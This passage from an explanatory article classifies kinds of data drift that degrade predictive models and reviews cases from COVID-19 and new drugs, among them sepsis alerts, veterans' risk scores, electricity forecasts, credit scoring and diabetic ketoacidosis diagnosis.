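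**Target drift** is a change in the mechanism that produces the outcome. It changes P(Y|X) but leaves P(X) the same unless the outcome affects some of the inputs. In the records, the protective drug changes P(Y|X) but not P(X), since heart attacks don't influence an earlier blood test.

**Confounder drift** is a change in a common cause of an input and the outcome. Suppose smoking raises both the marker and the risk of a heart attack, but the hospital does not record who smokes. Smokers make up 20% of patients. Half of them have a high marker, as do 12.5% of non-smokers, so 20% of all patients have a high marker, and half of those smoke. Among patients with a high marker, the risk is 60% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers, which averages 40%. If no patients smoked, the risk for a high marker would fall to 20%, but the model would still predict 40%. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) would have changed,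 although the effects of the marker and smoking on the heart would not.

The proof is that P(Y|X) is an average of P(Y | X, smoking), weighted by how common smoking is among patients with that marker, and only the weights have changed. Barboza and colleagues also show that the effect of setting the marker, for a patient whose smoking status is known, is the same before and after smoking disappears. The effect averaged over all patients does change. If a doctor could set every patient's marker to high, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% would have a heart attack before smoking disappears, and 20% would afterwards. If the hospital recorded smoking and used it as an input, its disappearance would be an input shift.

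**Structural drift** is a change in which variables directly cause which others. In the paper's example, demand for a product depends only on its price until a new policy makes demand depend on a tax as well. The effect on P(X) and P(Y|X) depends on where the changed causal link is.

The classification leaves out changes in who gets into the records. Suppose 10% of people have severe heart failure, 10% have severe asthma, and the two are independent. A hospital that admits only people with at least one of them will find heart failure in 10% of its asthma patients and in all of its other patients. In a model trained there, asthma would appear to protect strongly against heart failure. If the hospital starts admitting everyone, the rate of heart failure becomes 10% in both groups, although neither disease has changed. Butler and colleagues use these two diseases to make the point, and conclude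 that a changed mechanism, a shifted hidden common cause and a changed selection rule can all have the same effect on P(Y|X) but need different repairs.

### How far the kinds can be told apart

Barboza and colleagues ran simulations to see whether each kind of drift leaves its own trace. They drew three causal graphs, one with six variables besides the outcome and two with ten, and generated ten datasets for each graph and each kind of drift. Each dataset had 20,000 rows and nine sudden changes, one every 2,000 rows. They restored the original model before each change so that all nine had the same starting point.

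They measured the change in the inputs by comparing the latest 200 rows with the original ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. To estimate the change in P(Y|X), they fitted one logistic regression to recent rows and another to the original data, then compared their predictions. They also tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that predicted Y for each row before learning from it.

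| Kind of drift | Measured change in inputs | Measured change in P(Y\|X) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | yes | yes | low to moderate |
| Endogenous | yes | yes | moderate to high |
| Confounder | yes | yes | moderate |
| Target | none | yes | moderate to high |
| Structural | varies | varies | varies |

It is mainly target drift that has a distinct pattern, although the paper describes all these patterns as distinct. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift have the same entries in the first two columns. They differ only in how much accuracy falls, and those ranges overlap. Barboza and colleagues do accept that such patterns are not enough to identify which mechanism changed.

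The result for exogenous drift is also odd, because the measured P(Y|X) changed even though a change in how often an observed input takes each value cannot alter it. This probably happened because logistic regression separates outcomes with straight boundaries, while the simulated outcomes had complicated ones, so the best straight boundary moved when the inputs moved. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) had warned in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that even when P(Y|X) is constant, a rule learned from limited data may fit well only where the inputs used to be common, so an input shift can still hurt a real model. This can't happen with a marker that is only high or low, as long as the records include plenty of patients of each sort, but it can happen with an age or blood pressure outside the range of the training data.

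In one of the three graphs, some of the inputs were effects of the outcome. In that graph, target drift barely reduced accuracy when the mechanisms were linear, because the tree had learned to predict the outcome from its effects, and these still followed the outcome whatever produced it. But accuracy dropped sharply when one of the structural changes cut the link from the outcome to one of those effects. When two kinds of drift happened at once, their traces mostly added up, and adding target drift to another kind reduced accuracy further.

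A final experiment used real records from an electricity market to predict whether the price would rise or fall. Barboza and colleagues inferred a causal graph from the first 22,656 rows, trained a small neural network to imitate each mechanism, and generated artificial rows to give several learning programs a head start. With 10,000 artificial rows, accuracy over the next 500 real rows rose from 80.2% to 83.3% for one program and from 80.1% to 85.8% for another. Those programs received each true outcome immediately. When outcomes arrived late, 100 artificial rows raised a third program's accuracy over the next 100 real rows from 71.8% to 80.8%, but 10,000 lowered it to 61.0%. Barboza and colleagues explain that the artificial data may come from an outdated regime. If so, the generator still relied on the assumption that its mechanisms held, even though it used a causal graph.

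### When the outcome causes the input

So far the inputs have mostly come before the outcome, but in many prediction tasks the outcome comes first. A model that recognises handwritten digits, for example, uses the ink to predict the digit the writer intended, and that intention caused the ink. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and show that it behaves differently from causal prediction when the world changes.

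Their argument rests on an assumption that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common the cause is. If X causes Y, then P(Y|X) is the mechanism, and a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y). What the model needs is then a mixture of the mechanism and the frequency of the cause, by Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

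Suppose an illness gives 90% of its sufferers a fever, and 10% of people without it have a fever for other reasons. If 10% of people are ill, then out of 1,000 people, 90 are ill and feverish and 90 are well and feverish, so a feverish person has a 50% chance of being ill. If the share of people who are ill falls to 1%, those numbers become 9 and 99, and the chance falls to 9/108, or 8.3%. P(Y|X), here the probability of illness given fever, has changed even though the illness causes fever just as often as before.

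In the terms of Barboza and colleagues, this is exogenous drift if nothing in the model causes the illness, but it is not an input shift, because the variable that changed is the outcome. It is usually called label shift, which means that P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often leaves unstated what happens to P(X) and P(Y|X). In the fever example, both change. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the opposite case, in which a flu season makes pneumonia more common and so raises the chance that someone with its symptoms has it. P(Y|X) stays the same when the input completely determines the outcome, a case mentioned in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). For example, if every sufferer has a particular rash and nobody else does, anyone with the rash has the illness, however rare it becomes.

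Label shift is easier to repair than most changes. A doctor who knows that prevalence has dropped to 1% can use Bayes' rule to work out, without retraining, that a patient with a fever now has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the inputs alone may be enough to find the new prevalence. Here the share of people with a fever has fallen from 18% to 10.8%, and the only prevalence p that fits 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.108 is 1%. The inputs alone are not enough when the input causes the outcome, because they then carry no information about P(Y|X).

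But the repair works only if the mechanism is unchanged. Suppose the illness is as common as ever, but a new medicine has reduced the share of sufferers with a fever from 90% to 18%. In 1,000 people, 18 are ill and feverish and 90 are well and feverish, so the share with a fever is again 10.8%. The doctor who sees only temperatures would conclude that 1% of people are ill when 10% are. Among the 892 people without a fever, the corrected model would predict one ill person, but there would be 82. Before applying any correction, one has to know whether the illness or its symptoms changed, which can't be determined from temperatures alone.

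### A cause the model has no variable for

The medicine and the two heart drugs were all causes that were not among the model's variables. A new-variable change is the arrival of such a cause, and none of the five kinds of drift includes it. Structural drift comes closest, but in the simulations every structural change added or removed links between variables already in the graph.

One can describe the protective drug as target drift, with the risk for a high marker falling from 40% to 10%, only while everyone in the high group takes it. If half of them take it, their risk is 10%, the others' is still 40%, and the average is 25%. A model retrained on new records of the marker will predict 25%, a risk that no patient in the group has. If 90% later take the drug, the average becomes 13% and the model is wrong again, although the drug works as it did before. Retraining on the old columns can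 correct a model after a mechanism changes, but here the hospital needs a new column recording who takes the drug. A similar column for the cosmetic drug would separate the low group into 10 patients at 40% risk and 80 at 5%.

Richens and Everitt (2024) draw this boundary formally in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They study agents that must cope with changed conditions, and they represent the changes as interventions, which may replace a variable's mechanism and even give it different direct causes. They note that some changes do not naturally take this form, such as changing the set of variables or introducing selection bias.

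A new treatment can count as either kind of change, depending on which variables the model contains. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. They count this as an intervention because their model already contains the diseases and symptoms that the treatment acts on, including ones nobody observes. The hospital's model has only the marker and heart attacks, with no variable for what the drug does in the body or for who takes it.

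A new cause can also appear in the data under an existing column. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues note that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Experts can change what a column means without changing its name by redefining a condition, as they did when they changed the criteria for sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure.

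Once a new variable has appeared, it is formally correct, and convenient, to treat it as an old one that had never varied. The hospital's old records could have had a column for the protective drug with "no" in every row, and the drug's arrival would then be exogenous drift, a change in how often the column reads "yes". But to include that column beforehand, the hospital would have needed one for every drug not yet invented, which is McCarthy's qualification problem again, with drugs in place of bridges and helicopters. Even with the column, the model could not have learned from the old records what happens to patients who take the drug, because every row would have read "no".

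## What happened to deployed models during COVID-19?

COVID-19 was a new-variable change for almost every model in use at the start of 2020, because the records those models had learned from contained neither the virus nor a national lockdown. Many of them produced bad predictions or a flood of warnings, though the published evidence often can't show why. (These are better called failures than "model collapse", which now usually means the decay of models trained on synthetic data.)

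### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

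| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients triggering an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

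Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the rise in the share does not show that the model had stopped working. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Sicker patients should trigger more alerts, which could explain the rise.

The cancellations alone can't explain the rise in alerts. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, from 14% of the remaining patients. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose records at least made them look sicker. Many probably were sicker, since more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

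An unaltered model's number of alerts per patient can change only if its inputs change, so the alert counts show that P(X) changed but not whether P(Y|X) changed too. Michigan may have been right to pause the alerts either way. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and that many hospitals designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19.

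### A risk score for five million veterans

For one model in national use, researchers did compare predictions with outcomes. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) scores the veterans in its primary care every week for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It trained this version of the model on records from 2016. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the December scores for about 5.5 million veterans a year and checked what had happened to them by the following March. They treated the top tenth of scores as high-risk. Their figures give the following percentages:

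| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Veterans who went into hospital or died | The same, among high-risk veterans | Share of these outcomes that fell in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

The model still identified about half of the veterans who would be hospitalized or die. Fewer veterans had these outcomes, but the high-risk group was still a tenth of all veterans, so it contained more false positives. Kolla and colleagues put the increase in false positives between the first and last years at 18,288 people. The VA also tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. This figure became less meaningful because, among high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who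 neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69% in two years.

Kolla and colleagues attribute the decline to the outcome becoming rarer and to shifts in 19 inputs, mostly records of visits, hospital stays and laboratory tests. They did not test whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, but their averages suggest that it had. An input shift alone should have left the average prediction correct, as with the sicker population in the blood marker example. But the average prediction hardly moved while the actual rate fell by a fifth. Retraining the model without the shifted inputs also didn't help.

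But most of this change came too early for COVID-19 to be the main cause. The big drop, from 3.9% to 3.1%, is in the outcomes for December 2019 scores, and the pandemic can have affected only the last few weeks of that 90-day period. A year later, the predictions were too high by about the same proportion, roughly a quarter. This suggests that the mechanism changed mostly before the pandemic and the inputs shifted later. The mechanism may also have changed during the pandemic without affecting the overall rate, because deaths and hospital stays count as one outcome and one may have risen while the other fell.

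The VA model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable and did not reveal any of this. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, it stays the same when every prediction is a quarter too high.

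### Models that predict deaths in hospital

The AUROC can also fall even when every predicted risk is correct. In the blood marker example, the model has an AUROC of 0.77 when 20% of patients have a high marker. If that share rises to 80% and the risks stay the same, the AUROC falls to 0.63, because most patients now have the same score and the model can't rank them against each other.

This makes it hard to interpret two studies from Munich, where researchers trained models on a university hospital's records to predict which surgical patients would die. They tested the models on past data, so these are simulations of deployment. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, trained two models on patients treated up to March 2020, one made of decision trees (a method called XGBoost) and one a neural network. They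 then trained both kinds again with the first wave included. The table gives the AUROC in each period:

| | Before the pandemic | First wave | After first wave | Second wave | After second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Neural network | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Trees, retrained | | | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| Neural network, retrained | | | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.884 |

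The original tree model's accuracy dropped in the first wave and then almost fully recovered, while the neural network's fluctuated. But only 22 patients died in the first wave, and the tree model's 95% confidence interval for that period is 0.871 to 0.957, so even the drop could be due to chance.

Andonov and colleagues conclude that retraining too early can do harm if the change is temporary. That is plausible, but first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data. The retrained models were also worse on held-out patients from their own training period, scoring 0.923 for the trees and 0.877 for the network. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from chance differences between training runs.

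In a larger study at the same hospital, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to prevent the drop. They trained 269 models on 102,666 cases from 2014 to 2019. The models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged patients who die, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. They also trained models with less weight on older data, with only the latest six months of data, and with rescaled numerical inputs, but none of these changes prevented the drop.

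The reported declines were highly significant for most types of model. But all 269 models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so their agreement is only weak evidence that another 22 deaths would have been as hard to predict.

The inputs clearly shifted at this hospital. In the first wave, emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of cases, and patients were older and sicker. There were too few deaths to tell whether an operation became more dangerous for a given patient. The lower AUROC doesn't help, because an input shift could have caused it.

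*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) reports on two neural networks that intensive care doctors used through a phone app from January 2021. Both used 12 measurements to predict whether a patient would die. The developers had trained them on nearly 200,000 cases from public databases and did not retrain them. One network, which also estimated its own uncertainty, was correct for 95% of patients in 2021 and 83% in 2023, the same as the doctors. Its AUROC was 0.99 in 2021 and 0.88 in 2023, compared with 0.87 on the training databases.

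Epifano and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, and partly credit a training method that stopped the networks from relying on how rare deaths were in the training data. But they knew the outcome for only 21 patients in 2021 and 22 in 2023, so a single patient changes the accuracy by nearly five percentage points. Doctors had to enter the 12 values by hand during a crisis, and may well have done so for unusual patients. About 80% of the 2021 patients died, compared with 8% in the training data. The model kept its accuracy on these patients, but the sample is far too small to show whether P(Y|X) had changed.

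Two other German hospitals provide better evidence that models can keep working during a pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The two datasets held about 370,000 cases in total. The AUROC did not change significantly for any of the three conditions, and alerts did not surge.

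Calibration did change for sepsis and delirium, meaning that a given predicted risk no longer matched how often the condition occurred. If the models were correct to begin with, this is a sign that P(Y|X) changed. The cause may not be medical, though, because Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took those two diagnoses from the hospitals' discharge codes, and changes in coding can also alter the recorded rate. The shift in calibration was too small to affect how useful the models would have been for clinical decisions.

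### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have a product, and its app suggests a replacement when the chance is low. Delivery workers mark each item as found or not found, so the company learns whether an item was on the shelf much sooner than a hospital learns whether a patient survives, which may take weeks.

Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a metric for Instacart's predictions fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020. Vanian describes the metric loosely, so the figures may not be the share of correct predictions. Customers who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were suddenly clearing shops of it, as well as wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese.

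The drop in the metric alerted Instacart's engineers, who made three changes:

- They trained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, which gave it fewer examples but more recent ones.
- They updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, for hundreds of millions of items.
- They re-tuned the settings that control how it learns.

By June the metric was back to about 85%. It was still changing, and the engineers had to keep retraining, partly because the protests after the murder of George Floyd had affected which shops were open and what they had in stock.

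This was probably a mechanism change. Panic buying emptied shelves faster, so the same product in the same shop at the same hour was much less likely to be in stock. The figures alone don't prove this, because even a correct model would be less accurate when shelves are full half the time than when they are nearly always full. But the gain from using only recent data, together with the reports of stockpiling, makes a changed mechanism the more likely explanation.

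### French electricity demand under lockdown

Électricité de France (EDF), the country's main electricity provider, predicts demand with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for the effect of each input. The inputs include the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained a model of this kind on data from 2012 to August 2019 and compared it with several alternatives. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand:

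| | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model, given the date of the lockdown | | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model, adjusted with Italian data | | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

In the first month of lockdown, the standard model kept overestimating demand, and its error was about three and a half times its usual size. The errors were obvious because actual demand is reported every half hour. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

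The adaptive model multiplies each curve by a factor and uses a method called a Kalman filter to revise the factors after each new observation. How fast it revises them depends on how much change the filter is set to allow for. Obst and colleagues got the 2.73% error by setting it to allow for a large change at the start of the lockdown. Unlike the breakdown service's predictor, the filter can take an exception like this into account, but a person still has to supply the date of the change.

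Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues also adjusted the French model using the changes they had seen in Italian demand. Over the first two days of the French lockdown, this cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

One forecast in the mix treated every day as a Saturday, since weekdays under lockdown had come to resemble Saturdays. On its own this forecast was poor, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it was too low while the others were too high, and adding it cut the mix's error that month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

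This case has the clearest evidence of a mechanism change. The training data included many Tuesdays in March with ordinary temperatures, so those inputs were not new. The previous day's demand was unusually low, which is an input shift, but the relation between one day's demand and the next had also changed. When Obst and colleagues adjusted the whole model to the lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for Mondays and rose for Saturdays. The old model had learned that demand rises after a Sunday, but under lockdown it barely rose.

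Lockdowns changed electricity demand, but the model had no input variable for them. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) adds one in hindsight, using the actual lockdown dates for France and Germany. The extended model estimated that lockdowns lowered demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, but it still had trouble capturing the change in demand accurately. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no variable gives every day of a lockdown the same effect, whereas French demand fell gradually over the first weeks.

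### Credit scores and payment holidays

A credit model predicts whether a borrower will fail to repay, and one of its main inputs is whether the borrower has missed past payments. In 2020 governments changed what that record meant. Under the CARES Act, a US relief law, homeowners with federally backed mortgages could suspend payments without penalty, and the government paused payments on the student loans it held. Lenders can normally report a paused loan as past due, but the act required them to report these loans as "current" (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*).

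Suppose 900 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers pay on time, and 2% of them later default. The other 100 miss a payment, and 20% of them default. Now 60 of those 100 take a payment holiday instead, and the bank records them as up to date. If their risk hasn't changed, the up-to-date group has 18 + 12 = 30 defaults among 960 people, or 3.1%, while the model still predicts 2%. As with the cosmetic drug in the blood marker example, the inputs look healthier but the risk is the same.

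Real credit scores rose, as expected. Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021) reports that mortgage borrowers who took a payment holiday gained 14 points on average in the first year, and those with scores below 620 gained 57. But only 13% of mortgage borrowers took one, and the rest also gained 7 points, so mortgage holidays can't explain most of the average increase. Goodman and colleagues think payment holidays were the main reason fewer people had low scores, but they also mention income support and lower spending.

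Those other causes reduced real risk, at least for a while. Missed payments usually rise with unemployment, but *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) found that they fell during a historic rise in unemployment. Government support therefore also acted partly like the protective drug. A model that relied on unemployment would have predicted too many missed payments in 2020, and one that relied on payment records might have predicted too few once the support ended.

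There is some evidence for the second error. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, looked at people whose credit scores had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, this group's rate of late credit card payments followed much the same pattern as everyone else's. The gap widened sharply for people whose scores had risen during the pandemic. This suggests that P(Y|X) changed, so that a higher score no longer meant the same drop in risk. But Sánchez and Mori compared the group with the whole population rather than with other people with the same scores, and they call their evidence suggestive.

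American lenders seem to have been wary of the new scores. Goodman and colleagues found little sign of increased lending to the people whose scores had risen most, and the approval rate for those people's credit applications fell early in the pandemic and stayed low. Lenders could see the problem without data on defaults because the reporting rule was public.

The evidence from Britain comes directly from banks that used the models, but it doesn't include error rates. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports an August 2020 survey in which about 35% of banks said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse. The survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), so roughly nine banks reported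 worse performance. Bholat and colleagues name rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays as likely causes and say that banks had to recalibrate their models. The survey covered all kinds of models, not only credit models, and its answers don't show whether the inputs shifted or the mechanism changed.

British rules changed the meaning of a missed payment too. The PRA, which regulates banks, said a payment holiday would not start the count of days past due or put a borrower in arrears. In further guidance, the Bank of England warned that a loan could have become much riskier, or even be in default, without being past due.

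These rules affect the outcome as well as the inputs, because many credit models define default as a payment a certain number of days late. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes tests of US mortgage models that predict whether a loan will ever be at least 90 days late, and warns that payment holidays changed how this outcome was measured. Although unemployment had briefly reached 14.8%, the recorded default rate was 0.68% for loans made in 2020 and 1.00% for those made in 2021, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% for the earlier loans used to develop the models. A lender that checked its predictions against such records could have found the predictions accurate, or even too pessimistic, while some of its borrowers were making no payments.

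## What happens to a model when a new drug or device appears?

The models in use in early 2020 had no column for the virus or lockdowns, but both reached almost everyone within weeks. Instacart could repair its model by discarding older records because the same panic buying affected shops everywhere. A new drug usually spreads over years and reaches only some patients. As with the protective drug in the blood marker example, a model with no column for the new drug can't distinguish patients who take it from those who don't, so retraining on recent records corrects only the average prediction.

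How badly a model fails depends largely on whether the new cause acts through variables that the model already has.

### New cancer drugs and an old survival model

When cancer spreads to an arm or leg bone, surgeons can strengthen the bone before it breaks. The operation may not be worthwhile for someone with less than three months to live, so surgeons need to estimate how long the patient will survive. One survival model was trained on data from 1,090 patients who had surgery at two Boston hospitals between 1999 and 2016. De Groot, Ramsey and colleagues (2023), in *Does the SORG Machine-learning Algorithm for Extremity Metastases Generalize*, tested it on 406 patients from the same hospitals between 2016 and 2020.

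| | Training patients | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 63 | 67 |
| Slow-growing tumours | 42% | 34% |
| Earlier drug treatment for cancer | 62% | 67% |
| Died within 90 days | 28% | 23% |
| Died within a year | 59% | 51% |

The later patients were older and fewer of them had slow-growing tumours, yet fewer of them died. The model overestimated their risk of death. Its calibration figures imply that about 34% of patients given a 50% chance of dying within 90 days did die. A change in the inputs alone should have left the predictions accurate, so P(Y|X) had probably changed.

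New cancer drugs came into wide use during those years, including checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours. The model has a single yes-or-no input for earlier drug treatment, which covers chemotherapy, hormones, targeted drugs and immunotherapy. A patient who had one of the new drugs in 2019 therefore has the same value for this input as one who had chemotherapy in 1999.

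To see whether the new drugs explained the errors, de Groot and colleagues examined the 38 patients whom the model had wrongly predicted to die. Of these, 84% had received the new drugs, compared with 55% of the other patients, and 76% had responded well, compared with 23%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 38 are in the group only if they survived, and survivors are more likely to have responded to a drug and have had more time to receive one. De Groot and colleagues also warn against treating the drugs as the only reason, and mention better diagnosis and surgery.

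Adding a column for immunotherapy would help only partly, because doctors may not know at the time of surgery whether a patient will receive it later. De Groot and colleagues recommend checking and retraining such models at least every five years. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* describes a simpler repair, which keeps each input's effect as estimated from all the records and re-estimates only the baseline risk from recent patients. At best, this too corrects only the average predicted risk.

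### A drug that works through the model's inputs

One would expect old survival models to have failed badly for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the lungs. Drugs called CFTR modulators help the faulty protein behind the disease work better. The first, ivacaftor, reached a small group of American patients in 2012, and a three-drug combination extended the benefits to nearly 90% of American patients from late 2019. The US death rate from the disease fell by 0.8% a year until 2018 and then by 16.2% a year until 2021, according to *Cystic fibrosis-related mortality in the United States from 1999 to 2020*.

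But one survival equation from 2001 did well, although it came entirely from patients who had never taken a modulator. Its nine inputs include lung function, weight and the number of flare-ups a year. In *Calibration and validation of modeled 5-year survival predictions*, McGarry, Bhaiwala and colleagues (2023) took ivacaftor's effects on those three inputs from clinical trials and fed the improved values into a simulation built around the equation. The simulation predicted that 3.4% of patients on ivacaftor would die within five years, compared with 3.1% in a US patient registry.

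Several of these researchers worked for Vertex, which makes the drug. Before they corrected the simulation, it predicted that 17% of untreated patients would die, but only 6.0% did. To correct it, McGarry and colleagues stopped adjusting each patient's starting risk for individual characteristics and raised the median survival in the reference population from 39.7 to 45 years. They tuned these changes to untreated patients only, so the result for ivacaftor is still a fair test, though it is based on only about 25 deaths (3.1% of the registry's 805 treated patients).

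The equation probably worked because ivacaftor prolongs life mainly by improving the equation's inputs, such as lung function and weight. If a treated patient has about the same risk as an untreated patient with the same lung function and weight, the drug causes only an input shift. *Evaluation of a five-year predicted survival model for cystic fibrosis* found a similar result for an older model in later groups of patients. The effect of each input had hardly changed, but the baseline risk had fallen, so the model's estimate of it needed correcting.

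Cruder rules can go out of date without a new drug. Guidelines from 1998 advised doctors to refer patients for a lung transplant when their lung function fell below 30% of normal, because fewer than half of these patients would live two more years. *Lung transplant referral practice patterns* reports that survival in this group had more than tripled by the 2019 revision. The three-drug combination arrived only at the end of that period, so most of the gain probably came from better ordinary care.

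*Modeling cystic fibrosis patient prognosis* presents charts for predicting survival and transplants in cystic fibrosis. Its full title ends with "prior to highly effective modular therapy", a warning that the charts apply to the period before that treatment. Trained predictors normally come without such a warning, and this one only helps someone who reads the title.

### Ketoacidosis without high glucose

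Diabetic ketoacidosis is an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat, and acids called ketones build up in the blood. The lack of insulin also raises blood glucose, so doctors have long used high glucose as a sign of the condition. *Severe euglycemic diabetic ketoacidosis of multifactorial etiology* lists American criteria that include glucose above 250 mg/dL, acidic blood and ketones. In studies from the 1980s and 1990s, only 1% to 3.2% of patients with ketoacidosis had near-normal glucose.

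SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of diabetes drugs, make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. They lower blood glucose even when insulin is low, so ketones can build up while glucose looks almost normal. *Recognizing Euglycemic Diabetic Ketoacidosis in the Era of SGLT2 Inhibitors* (Serrano Reyes, Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 51-year-old man who needed intensive care soon after starting one of these drugs, with a glucose level of 160. *Euglycemic diabetic ketoacidosis associated with sodium-glucose cotransporter-2 inhibitor use* (Diaz-Ramos, Eilbert and Marquez, 2019) notes that normal or slightly raised glucose often delays the diagnosis of ketoacidosis. *Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitor (SGLT2i) as a Primary Preventative Agent* recommends testing blood for ketones because the drugs may make urine tests unreliable.

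This is a real case like the example of the medicine that suppresses a fever without curing the illness. The glucose rule came from doctors, but a model trained on records from the 1990s would have learned the same pattern and would rate ketoacidosis as very unlikely at a glucose of 160.

The change could also be hard to see in a hospital's totals. Ketoacidosis is rare among people who take these drugs, at 0.1% to 0.5% over four to eight years in the major trials. *SGLT2 Inhibitors Between Benefits and Euglycemic Ketoacidosis* puts the risk of the near-normal-glucose form at seven times the usual level. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 cases of ketoacidosis used to take this form, and a tenth of diabetic patients start on the drugs. That tenth now has 14 such cases instead of 2, and the other patients still have 18. The total is 32 among 1,012 cases of ketoacidosis, or 3.2%, still within the range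 from the 1980s and 1990s. Nearly half of the 32 cases are in patients on the new drugs, but the hospital can see this only if it records who takes them.

Doctors could amend the rule that diabetic ketoacidosis requires glucose above 250. *Euglycemic Diabetic Ketoacidosis-Like State During the Treatment of Diabetic Ketoacidosis* reports that the American and European diabetes associations set no strict glucose threshold for the diagnosis. In a trained model, the same rule may depend on thousands of parameters, none of them labeled as the glucose threshold.

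### A software upgrade in breast screening

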